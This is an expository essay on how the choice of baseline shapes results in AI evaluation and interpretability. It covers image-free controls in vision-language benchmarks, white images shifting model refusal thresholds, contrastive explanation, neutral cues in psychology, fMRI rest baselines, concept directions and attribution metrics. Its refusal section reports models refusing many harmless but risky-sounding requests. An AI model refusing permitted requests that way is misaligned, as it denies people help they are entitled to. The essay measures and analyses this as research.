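They kept the prompts the same in both runs, including the request to answer from the image. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions in 30 subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions (47.9%) correctly without the images and 76.0% with them, so its mirage score is 63%. Without the images, the four models they tested kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99% and were highest on the medical benchmarks.

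Lucky guesses inflate the ratio of accuracy without images to accuracy with them. MMMU-Pro has four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%. Without the images, GPT-5.1 kept 63% of its accuracy but only about 45% of its advantage over guessing, which fell from 51 points to 22.9.

The distortion is greater for weak models and for tests with few options. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, tested 20 models on 960 questions with two options each. CLIP-B/16, an older model, scored 57.3% with the real images and 48.6% with grey ones. Its mirage score would be 85%, although it did no better than guessing without the real images. GPT-4.1 scored 87.0% with images and 59.6% without. Its mirage score would be lower, at 69%, even though GPT-4.1, unlike CLIP-B/16, could answer some questions from the text.

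Asadi and colleagues also state that every model's accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them, but some of their own counts don't fit this. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32.1%) correctly without images and scored 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points.

In one study, researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and options must therefore contain patterns that reveal many of the answers.

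### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly without the image. When the models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed about three-quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. MicroVQA shrank from 1,042 questions to 240.

Many questions may have been removed only because a model guessed correctly. If three models guess at random among five options, at least one of them will be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). Chance alone could therefore remove about half of a benchmark, even if the text gives no clues to the answers.

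The cleaned scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This is probably because the cleaning kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly without the image, so whenever it gave the same answer with the image, it was wrong again. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures and recommend them only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

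### Telling the model that the image is missing

Researchers often run a blind control by telling the model there is no image and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested whether this gives the same result as removing the image without saying so. When the prompt didn't mention the missing image, GPT-5.1 answered about 44% of the questions correctly on MicroVQA, 44% on the medical test MedXpertQA-MM and 48% on MMMU-Pro. Its accuracy was lower on all three when the prompt said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored higher without the notice in 23, lower in five and the same in two.

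They suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the visible text, while a model that assumes there is an image also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. This is possible, but besides mentioning the missing image, the added instruction asked for a guess and a written reason, either of which could affect accuracy. A cleaner comparison would mention the missing image and change nothing else.

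The prompt's wording affects how much the images seem to contribute in a blind control, where the model answers without them. Suppose a model scores 76% with images, 48% without them when the prompt doesn't mention that they are missing, and 40% when it does. The images then seem to contribute 28 points by the first control and 36 by the second. Benchmark designers who ask models to guess and then delete the questions the models get right may keep questions that a model in an ordinary test can still answer without using the image.

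Silent removal is the better control for an ordinary test score, because the prompt stays the same. But a reply such as "I don't see a picture" counts as a wrong answer, so a model that points out the missing image will get a lower blind score than one that guesses, and will appear to depend more on images. Reporting how often each model declined to answer would show this.

### A benchmark that small models fail without images

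Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, got a very different result. They collected 540 images and questions from 21 public benchmarks and ran six of the smaller open models with and without the images. On the original questions, the models scored 40 to 69% with the images and only 5 to 9% without them, so none of these models can have a mirage score above about 23%.

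They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each image. It based three of these on the original question or on smaller questions about details, and one on the image alone. Because the images stay the same, any difference between the versions comes from the questions. Without the images, the six models scored between 1% and 9% across all versions.

The questions written from the image alone were the hardest. Five of the six models scored only 10 to 16% on them even with the images. A model that scores 10% can't lose more than 10 percentage points when a researcher removes the image, so a small drop doesn't mean the image is unimportant.

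Several differences could explain why Asadi and colleagues found much higher scores without images than Singla and colleagues did. Scores of 5 to 9% would be surprising on a multiple-choice test with four or five options, where guessing gives 20 to 25%. Singla and colleagues had another model mark the answers, and it would presumably mark a reply wrong if it said no image was visible. They also ran the blind control only on small open models, while Asadi and colleagues used leading commercial ones, which have more general knowledge and may have been trained on more of the benchmarks.

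How much images help also depends on the subject matter. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* used questions from ten fields, and the images raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the field, so no single figure can describe how much vision-language models rely on text. Singla and colleagues conclude that their questions can't be answered from text alone, but they have shown this only for six small models.

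### Black, noisy and altered pictures on the same questions

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, compared several kinds of damaged picture on the same questions. Their "no image" condition is actually an all-black picture, because some models can't run without an image. One of their tests, POPE, asks whether a certain object is in a photograph, and "yes" is correct about half the time. These are the accuracies for three of the seven models:

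| Model | Original photograph | All black | Three-quarters black | 75% random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 50% | 81% | 60% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 50% | 76% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94% | 57% | 80% | 54% |

A model can score 50% by always answering "no" rather than by guessing. When Lan and colleagues repeated the test with "unknown" as a third option, four of the seven models answered "no" to all 300 questions about black pictures. That answer is always correct for a black picture, but it scores 50% because the answer key refers to the original photographs.

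The "unknown" option shows another difference between the baselines. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B never chose it for an all-black picture, but they chose it 78% and 81% of the time when the photograph was 75% noise. They apparently treated the black picture as empty and the noisy one as unreadable. A researcher who wanted to know whether these two models can express uncertainty would get opposite answers from the two baselines. (The other five models seldom chose "unknown" with either.)

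Models also differed greatly when asked to describe a black picture. Gemma-3-12B named at least one object that wasn't in the original photograph in 99.9% of its replies and Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 95.5%, while InternVL3-8B and Molmo-7B never did. Lan and colleagues caution that such extreme results may partly reflect how the scoring handles unusual replies.

As a matched baseline, Lan and colleagues edited 117 photographs to replace the object in question with an unrelated one, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. The correct answer was then always "no", but six models still answered "yes" in 27 to 63% of cases. The black pictures show that the models' answers depend on the image, but much of this dependence is on the surrounding scene, so a model may report a kettle just because the photograph shows a kitchen.

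Unrelated images also affect models differently from blank ones. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* measured how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the picture supported the question. The rate was 73.9% with an all-black picture, 37.5% with a wrong picture from the same field, such as another patient's scan, and 23.7% with a picture from a different field. These rates come from a judge model that tended to report more unsupported answers than human judges did.

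In a training experiment in the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary examples together with black pictures for which the right reply was to decline. Its rate of unsupported answers fell to zero on black pictures but was 91.6% on both kinds of wrong picture. A test with only black pictures would therefore have suggested that the problem was solved. Training on black pictures didn't cause the high rate, since fine-tuning on ordinary examples alone produced a similar one.

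### When one study mixes two controls

For their blind controls, Kang and colleagues gave twelve models only the question and the options, and gave the other eight a uniform grey image as well. The paper reports the two groups together, with accuracy of 49 to 60% without the image, where guessing would give 50%.

Eight of the models received a grey image because six of them can't answer without an image. Those six compute separate representations of the image and the text and then compare them. The text-only group averaged 54.6% and the grey-image group 51.7%, but the two groups contain different kinds of model, and no model received both controls. The difference could therefore come from the control or from the kind of model. Giving the twelve text-only models a grey image as well would have shown which.

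For one of the twelve scores, the researchers also had to substitute Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was no longer available when they ran the blind control. These problems do little harm to their argument, which only needs to show that most of the accuracy comes from the images, but they make the figures a poor basis for ranking the models by how much they rely on text.

### A white canvas changes how often models refuse

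Zhang and colleagues attached a plain white image to written requests that never mention an image, whereas the studies so far asked questions about the picture. They sent 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones to 17 open models. They tested five of the models with reasoning mode both on and off, which makes 22 settings. They calculated the refusal threshold c from the refusal rates on the two sets, as Gupta and Tanwisuth did for system messages.

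Of the 17 settings in which the white image clearly moved the threshold, ten became stricter and seven looser. The table shows one example of each, with the refusal rates for a photograph added:

| Model | Requests | Text only | White image | One photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Harmless | 40.0% | 74.1% | 77.6% |
| | Harmful | 90.1% | 96.8% | 97.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Clean" version | Harmless | 20.9% | 4.8% | 7.2% |
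| | Harmful | 61.8% | 29.3% | 35.6% |

In 14 settings, the image clearly changed the refusal rate on both sets of requests, and the two rates always moved in the same direction, as expected if the threshold changed. A second judge model gave almost the same shifts, and 16 of the 17 remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues can't explain why some models become stricter and others looser. Even closely related models can change in opposite directions. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to follow instructions became stricter, while the version trained to reason became looser. The "Mixed" version of LLaVA-1.5-7B became stricter, unlike the "Clean" version in the table.

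The effect seems to come from the presence of an image rather than from its blankness. Across the 22 settings, the shifts from the white image correlated at 0.97 with those from one ordinary photograph. A smaller image usually worked almost as well as the standard one. Zhang and colleagues tried only a white blank image, but if a photograph has nearly the same effect, the choice between white and grey is unlikely to matter much.

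An image also makes the input longer, so they tested neutral filler text with the same number of tokens as the image. The image clearly shifted the threshold in 15 settings, and the filler failed to reproduce that shift in 11 of them. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the image moved the threshold by 0.74 and the filler by 0.01. In two of the 11 settings, the filler moved the threshold in the opposite direction. In the other four, the filler had at least about as much effect as the image, so length could explain the shift. Other filler text might behave differently, as the experiments with lists of fruits and Fibonacci numbers suggest.

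### Blocking attention to the image

The next experiments tested how a blank image affects the answer. In 19 of the settings, the image came after the request. Because the models process tokens from left to right, the image could not change how they processed the request. The threshold still moved clearly in 14 of these settings. The image must therefore have acted through the tokens after the request, including the first tokens of the model's answer.

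To test this, Zhang and colleagues prevented every position after the image from attending to the image's tokens. The tokens stayed in place, so the input was as long as before, but later positions could no longer use information from them. The table shows the share of requests that the models refused:

| Model and requests | Text only | White image | White image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
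| MiMo-VL-7B, harmless | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B "Clean", harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |

Blocking moved all of these rates most of the way back to the text-only level, or past it. Much of the shift therefore depends on later positions using the image's tokens, and extra length alone can't explain it. The evidence is less clear for LLaVA because its image came before the request, so the block also covered the request. For a fifth model, Kimi-VL, the change after blocking was too uncertain to count.

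Blocking a model's attention to an image is not equivalent to removing the image. With attention to the image blocked, MiMo-VL and Qwen3-VL-8B refused harmless requests 9 or 10 percentage points more often than with text only, although no information from the image could reach the answer. The image's tokens still shift the positions of later tokens, and the block itself may disturb the model, much as an unusual activation does in an ablation. The experiment can't separate these two causes.

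In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues also measured the average change the image made to the activations at the last input token. Adding this change to text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100, and subtracting it from requests with an image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. A random change of the same size made little difference. Changing the activations at this one token can therefore reproduce about half of the image's effect in this model.

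### Whether refusal depends on the text or the image

Li and colleagues also compared text-only requests with image conditions, including a blank image, in ten open models. They concluded that whether a model refuses "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Zhang and colleagues present their own results as a refutation of this work.

The new results contradict the second half of that sentence, at least for most of these models, but not the first half. The content of a request still matters more than whether an image accompanies it. The separation d′ between harmful and harmless requests is measured on the same scale as the shift in threshold, so the two can be compared. In all 22 settings, d′ with text only was larger than the shift from the white image. For the "Clean" LLaVA model, the figures were 1.11 and 0.85, and for Qwen3-VL-2B they were 1.53 and 0.73.

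Averaging over models could hide the blank image's effect. The 22 shifts have a mean absolute value of 0.42, but their mean is about −0.01 because the positive and negative shifts nearly cancel. A researcher who pooled all the models would conclude that a blank image is neutral, even though it shifts most of them.

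## Whether any input is neutral in itself

The white image changed how often most of Zhang and colleagues' models refused, so it was not neutral as a stand-in for "no image". It could still be a good baseline for a researcher who wants to know what the content of a photograph adds, because both conditions would then include the effect of attaching an image. This suggests that an input is neutral only for a particular question. The argument has three premises:

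1. These methods report a difference between a real input and a baseline.
2. The difference depends on both.
3. Nothing apart from the question asked singles out one baseline.

If all three are true, every such result is an answer to "why this rather than that?", and the baseline supplies the "that".

The first premise is the subtraction f(x) − f(x′) that all these methods share. The second is arithmetic, although some conclusions hold for every baseline. For example, Baseline Shapley gives no credit to a feature that never affects the output. Only the third premise is open to dispute.

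### Facts and foils

Philosophers reached a similar view of explanation well before it was applied to neural networks. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen considers the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" It may mean why Adam and not someone else, why an apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of throwing it away. "He was hungry" answers only the last. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast class, which the wording of the question often leaves unstated.

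Peter Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, calls the two halves of such a question the fact and the foil. A good answer cites something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the foil. Suppose Jones has paresis, a paralysis caused by late-stage syphilis, and Smith does not. If Jones had syphilis and Smith didn't, the syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith has paresis. It can't explain why Jones rather than Doe has it if Doe had syphilis too. Similarly, a feature gets no credit when it has the same value in the input and the baseline.

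*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) quotes a review of the social sciences by Tim Miller, who found that people's explanations always have the form "Why P rather than Q?" People often leave Q unstated. In *Norm Theory* (1986), which describes how people fill it in, Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller argue that an event brings its own alternatives to mind after it happens, and that people more readily imagine replacing something unusual with something usual than the reverse. In an earlier experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about a man who died in a crash on his way home. They tended to wish he had taken his usual route if he had taken an unusual one, or left work at the normal time if he had left early.

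This may be why an average input seems neutral to people. But the average isn't necessarily the right baseline for a model, because people differ in what they consider normal. A rejected loan applicant may compare themselves with a neighbour whose application succeeded, while the bank compares them with its typical applicant.

### Choosing the reference by asking the question

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, build this idea into Shapley explanations. The analyst chooses the references by first writing down a contrastive question, not by looking for an input without information, then computes credits against each reference and summarises them. To explain why grading software gave an essay a B+ rather than an A−, for example, they would compare it with essays that received an A−, not with all the essays.

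They tried this on a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. It gave one high-income applicant a risk of 0.28, which was too high for a loan. The table shows the average risk for two sets of references and the credit that four of the model's five features received.

| | All applications | Accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
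| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Debt compared with income | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Part of the change is that there is more to explain when the references have a lower risk. But the distribution also changed, with recently opened accounts receiving about three-quarters of the total credit in the first comparison and half in the second. An applicant who saw only the first column would conclude that income and debt had nothing to do with the rejection.

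Including every possible reference doesn't avoid the choice. Merrick and Taly explained a bicycle-hire model's prediction of 210 rentals in one hour. On average across all references, the hour of the day received a credit of only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature. Yet in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, the hour received the largest credit of any feature, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The average is correct for the dataset as a whole, but it hides how much the hour matters in most individual comparisons.

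A third model, which estimated whether people earn more than $50,000, gave a highly educated person a surprisingly low chance of about 6%. Merrick and Taly grouped references that produced similar credits. The person's education counted slightly in favour of a high income (+0.08) when compared with one group, which made up 28% of the data, but heavily against it (−0.47) when compared with another, which made up 2%. This method is good for finding contrasts to investigate, but it defines the groups by their credits, so an analyst who reported only one group would be choosing the comparison based on its result.

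### Neutral cues in psychology

Psychologists met the same problem in experiments on attention. In a task developed by Michael Posner, a cue indicates where a target will probably appear, and participants press a key when they see the target. *Visual attention*, a review, explains that Posner added a neutral cue, which gives no information about the location, to separate how much a correct cue helps from how much a misleading one hinders.

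Suppose responses take 300 milliseconds after a correct cue, 330 after a neutral one and 360 after a misleading one. Compared with the neutral cue, the correct cue speeds responses by 30 milliseconds and the misleading cue slows them by 30. If the neutral cue also makes people less alert and slows them by 20 milliseconds, these differences become 50 and 10. The difference between the correct and misleading cues is still 60.

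John Jonides and Robert Mack (1984) raised this objection in *On the Cost and Benefit of Cost and Benefit*. They argued that neutral cues often differ from informative ones in more than the information they carry. A neutral cue may be a less effective warning, or easier or harder to take in. In studies of word recognition, researchers often used a row of Xs as the neutral cue, so participants saw the same string repeatedly while the informative words changed. Jonides and Mack advised researchers to leave out the neutral condition unless they needed it, and otherwise to match it to the informative cues in everything except information.

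Making a neutral cue look like the other cues does not always make it neutral. Talsma, Sikkens and Theeuwes (2011), in *Stay Tuned*, used the letters a, b and c as cues and varied their meanings between participants, so that no letter was always the neutral one. With a long delay between cue and target, responses after the neutral cue were slower than after a correct cue and faster than after a misleading one, as expected. With shorter delays, responses after the neutral cue were no faster than after a misleading one. A researcher who tested only short delays would have found that misdirecting attention does not slow responses. Talsma and colleagues suggest that people take longer to process a cue that gives them no location.

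A second experiment replaced the neutral cue with an instruction to keep attention on the centre of the screen. Neither cue should have made participants shift their attention, but the new one produced a later change in brain activity that the neutral cue had not. The instruction may not be the only reason for the difference, because the targets after the new cue also appeared in the centre. Even so, the two conditions without a shift of attention were not equivalent.

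Neutral conditions can still be useful despite these problems. *Statistical learning in visual search reflects distractor rarity, not only attentional suppression* (Kerzel, Balbiani and colleagues, 2022) corrected an accepted conclusion by adding a neutral condition. Participants searched for a shape while a distracting colour appeared in one of eight positions. When 65% of the distractors appeared in the same position, a distractor there slowed people by 50 milliseconds, compared with 139 elsewhere. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed the whole 89-millisecond difference to people learning to suppress the frequent position.

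Kerzel and colleagues tested another group with distractors that were equally common in all positions and found a delay of 99 milliseconds. Suppression therefore explains about 49 of the 89 milliseconds, and the other 40 come from the surprise of seeing a distractor in a rare position. The two groups were almost equally fast without a distractor (834 and 837 milliseconds), which makes the comparison more credible. Equal frequency is a suitable baseline here because the question is about frequency.

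### Rest in brain imaging

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and researchers usually subtract the signal in one condition from that in another. For a long time, the obvious baseline was rest, when the participant lies in the scanner without a task. *Why should cognitive neuroscientists study the brain's resting state?* describes how researchers treated rest as a "passive null condition" until studies found a set of brain regions that are more active at rest than during demanding tasks.

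In *When Zero Is Not Zero*, Craig Stark and Larry Squire (2001) compared rest with several simple tasks, such as deciding whether a digit is odd or even. The medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming memories, was substantially more active during rest than during these tasks. Using rest as the baseline could therefore make the activity associated with memory shrink, disappear or change sign.

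Suppose the signal is 10 at rest, 8 during the digit task and 9 while a person studies pictures. Studying pictures then raises activity by 1 compared with the digit task, but lowers it by 1 compared with rest. A researcher who assumed that rest involves no mental activity would conclude from the second comparison that the region plays no part in studying pictures.

The problem persists in medicine, where surgeons use functional MRI to find which brain areas a patient needs for language. According to *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping*, rest is still a common baseline, although people consolidate memories and use language silently even in rest periods as short as three seconds. In one of the paper's examples, the map of language areas changes when the baseline is a tone-judgment task instead of rest.

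Rest also differs from one study to the next. *Spontaneous Brain Activity in the Default Mode Network* found significant differences between rest with open eyes and rest with closed eyes, and signs of a difference between two sessions with closed eyes. Some studies of attention disorders had used open eyes and others closed eyes, so their results are hard to compare.

The usual advice is to choose a baseline that suits the research question. *A Guide to Designing a Memory fMRI Paradigm for Pre-surgical Evaluation* recommends a baseline task that does not activate the hippocampus but does involve attention, language and movement, so that the subtraction removes them. Someone studying attention would need a different task. The same principle applies to counterfactual prompts.

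### Data with a real "absent" value

One of three serious objections to the third premise is that some data do have a value that means absence, such as zero for word counts or capital gains.

This settles how to represent absence, but an analyst may want to compare against something other than absence. In the income data, the highly educated person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the dataset. With zero as the baseline, capital gains received no credit. Against the reference group that the model gave an average chance of 99%, they received −0.70, by far the largest credit. Zero is the right baseline for finding what capital gains add to a person's score, but not for explaining why this person scores so far below the top group.

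### Inputs that a model learned to treat as empty

Another objection is that developers can give an input the role of "nothing" during training. The best-known example comes from image generators that start with random noise and remove it in steps. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a model on images with class labels, such as the name of an animal, but replaced some of the labels with an empty one. Later generators that work from text do the same with captions. At each step, such a generator makes one prediction with the user's caption and one with the empty caption, then exaggerates the difference:

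guided prediction = p(empty) + s × ( p(caption) − p(empty) )

With s = 1, this is the ordinary prediction for the caption. A larger s makes the picture follow the caption more closely.

The empty caption is in-distribution because it appears many times in training. It looks like an absent baseline but is a typical one, because its meaning comes from the training data. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict an average, so given an empty caption, it predicts approximately the average of all training images compatible with the noisy picture. If the data contain nine dogs for every cat, that prediction leans towards dogs.

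Users of image generators often replace the empty caption with a "negative prompt" such as "blurry, low quality", and the generator then moves away from blurry pictures instead of average ones. Training gave the empty caption a defined role, but users can still choose a different baseline.

Google's language model BERT was trained to fill in words that a mask token had replaced, and about 12% of the tokens in its training texts were masks. A sentence with one masked word therefore resembles BERT's training data, but a sentence made up entirely of masks does not. BERT also uses the surrounding words to predict the masked one. If an analyst masks "terrible" in "The food was terrible and I want my money back", a classifier built on BERT may still call the review negative, and "terrible" will get little credit. The comparison shows what the word adds to the rest of the sentence, not how negative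 it is by itself.

Training can therefore make an input a sound baseline for the purpose the model was trained to use it for. If a developer wants to know what a generator produces when the user writes no caption, the empty caption is the only correct choice, but that is because the developer is asking about that input.

### Criteria that pick out one baseline

It might also be possible to state a criterion that only one baseline meets, but the axioms behind the Shapley value do not provide one. The Shapley value is the only way of sharing credit that satisfies these axioms, which concern how to share a difference once the analyst has a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the many versions of the Shapley value in use give such different credits that the uniqueness result is meaningless for explaining models.

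Axioms can rule out a bad rule for choosing baselines. One axiom that Sundararajan and Najmi discuss requires a temperature to get the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Always using zero as the baseline violates it, as the conversion to kelvin showed. But the axiom doesn't help an analyst choose between 10°C and 20°C, because both satisfy it when they are converted to 50°F and 68°F.

Other criteria select a single baseline, apart from ties. Optimal ablation selects the constant that does the least damage, and Morasso and colleagues select the nearest undecided input. The choice is therefore not always arbitrary, because an analyst who has adopted such a criterion can calculate the baseline. But the analyst still needs a reason to prefer least damage to, say, the usual value, and that reason depends on what they want to find out.

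The third premise still makes a substantive claim even if, as a critic could object, any reason for a baseline counts as part of the question. It would be false if one baseline were right for every question people ask about a model, and the loan, income and memory examples all count against that. The premise also doesn't imply that every baseline is acceptable. The question determines the contrast, but whether a model responds sensibly to the chosen input depends on the model.

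### The reference texts behind a concept direction

The argument applies directly to concept directions, which researchers use to erase a concept from a language model or to detect or strengthen a trait in it. A trait's direction is the difference between the model's average activations on texts with the trait and on texts without it. Adding the direction to the model's activations should strengthen the trait, and measuring how far a text's activations lie along the direction should show how much of the trait is present. The texts without the trait are the reference, and researchers often call them neutral. Replacing them with another set changes the direction by the difference between the two sets' average activations, and this change is the same for every trait.

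Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for mood and one for how much the text resembles a story. Cheerful stories average (2, 6) and sad stories (−2, 6). The table's last column gives the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite.

| Reference texts | Average | Cheerful direction | Sad direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia articles | (0, 0) | (2, 6) | (−2, 6) | 0.8 |
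| Unemotional stories | (0, 6) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | −1 |

Cheerfulness and sadness seem almost the same when encyclopaedia articles are the reference, because both directions mostly represent storytelling. A detector based on the first cheerful direction would rate a sad story as more cheerful than a cheerful article with activations of (2, 0). Encyclopaedia articles contain no emotion, so they are neutral by the most obvious test, but they differ from the stories in other ways, a problem they share with the cues that Jonides and Mack criticised.

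Recent studies use different references. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compute directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. They average the model's activations over answers given under system messages that encourage the trait, then subtract the average for answers given under messages that discourage it. Both sets of answers follow an instruction about character, so the subtraction should remove the effect of having one. Subtracting the average for the model's default answers would leave that effect in.

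The drawback is that the direction runs from answers given when the trait is discouraged to answers given when it is encouraged. If the second set of messages makes the model kinder than usual, part of the "evil" direction is the absence of that extra kindness. A researcher who wants to know how a persona differs from the model's ordinary behaviour still needs the default answers.

For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic had a model write stories about many emotions and subtracted the average over all the emotions from the average for each one. This removes what the stories have in common, but the result depends on the list of emotions. If the list has three unpleasant emotions with a mood of −2 for every pleasant one with a mood of 2, the average mood is −1, and an unemotional story with a mood of 0 counts as slightly pleasant.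 The researchers used emotionally neutral texts for a different purpose, removing from the resulting directions the main ways in which those texts vary, since such variation is unlikely to be about emotion.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues compare a model's default character with the average of many characters it can play. They use the personas as the baseline for studying the default answers, which would be the natural baseline in a study of one persona.

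### Choosing a question to suit the answer

If the right baseline depends on the question, a researcher could try several baselines, keep the most convenient result and then state the question it answers. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a similar worry about van Fraassen's theory of explanation, which also lets context determine what counts as a relevant answer. They objected in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987) that, without limits on relevance, almost any fact could explain any other.

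Baselines leave researchers less freedom than that. Once a researcher has named the input, the baseline and the method, the model determines the result, and the researcher's conclusion must match the comparison. A lender could truthfully report that income received no credit in the comparison with all applications. This would not support the claim that income played no part in the rejection, because income receives a credit of 0.02 in the comparison with accepted applications. The two results don't conflict, so the lender can't use one to refute the other.

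A selective researcher can still mislead people without saying anything false. Few readers will notice that the phrase "compared with all applications" affects a sentence's meaning, and many reports leave it out. Merrick and Taly want the person who receives the explanation to choose the references, which helps here. A rejected applicant who asks for a comparison with accepted applications will learn about income and debt, even if the lender would have preferred to show something else.

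Writing down the question before seeing the results also limits this freedom. Kerzel and colleagues specified that a delay similar to the one at rare positions would point to suppression alone, a delay similar to the one at the frequent position would point to rarity alone, and anything in between would point to both. Because they had fixed these interpretations, the result from the equal-frequency baseline could have counted against any of the three explanations.

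## How to test whether the baseline decided the result

Experiments that test which of two baselines gives more accurate explanations usually need a baseline of their own. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a large network's output, so researchers usually test an explanation by deleting the features it ranks highest and recording how fast the output falls. A faster fall earns a better score. Deleting a feature means replacing it with something else, and that replacement is another baseline.

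*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes this dependence explicit for a score called faithfulness correlation. The researcher replaces many random groups of features, all of the same size, with a baseline and correlates the drop in the output with each group's total credit. The score can't be computed until the researcher has chosen the group size and the baseline.

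### Winning by sharing the scorer's baseline

An explanation can therefore score well just because it uses the same baseline as the metric that scores it. Take the model f = x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (6, 1). Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero ranks x₁ first, while saliency, an older method that uses only the slopes, ranks x₂ first.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Credit from integrated gradients, zero baseline | 6 | 3 |
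| Credit from saliency | 1 | 3 |
| Change in output when the scorer sets the feature to zero | 6 | 3 |
| Average change when the scorer adds random noise between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

*Back to the Baseline* proves that, for linear models, integrated gradients and three related methods get the best possible score when the scorer fills in zeros, while saliency and its variant SmoothGrad do when it adds uniform noise. The first scorer measures the effect of setting a feature to zero, and the second measures the effect of changing it a little, so the results don't conflict, although the paper treats them as a contradiction in the score.

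The problem also appears in real networks. The same paper scored more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs with ResNet-50, and their ranking changed considerably depending on the fill-in.

### Retraining the network after removal

A removal score can also mislead if the output falls because the damaged picture is off-distribution. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to rule this out with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). In every training and test image, they replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy meant a better ranking.

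In their control experiment, replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on pictures altered in the same way still reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop therefore seems to come from unfamiliar pictures rather than missing information, which is why they wanted to retrain.

When the model was retrained, integrated gradients and two other common methods did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy explanations, did far better than random.

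ROAR, however, tests a retrained network instead of the one the researcher set out to explain. Suppose the original network uses only x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. A correct explanation ranks x₁ first. When x₁ is removed, the retrained network learns to use x₂ and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both that the network changes and that redundant features cause this problem. They suggest measuring accuracy at several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone.

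### What the shape of the hole gives away

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation points to the object, so the researcher deletes it. The hole is now where the object was, and a retrained network can use its position to get the answer. Accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

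One way to test how much the positions of the deleted pixels reveal about an image's class is to train a network only on the masks, which record those positions and contain no colours. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained this way reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the deleted pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and adds a little noise. Researchers can delete the most important pixels first, where a fast fall in accuracy is good, or the least important first, where a slow fall is good. The table ranks integrated gradients (IG) and three variants from best to worst, with retraining in every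 case.

| Pixels deleted first | Filled with the average colour | Filled from the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | IG, VarGrad, Squared, SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad, IG, Squared, VarGrad |
| Least important | SmoothGrad, IG, Squared, VarGrad | SmoothGrad, IG, Squared, VarGrad |

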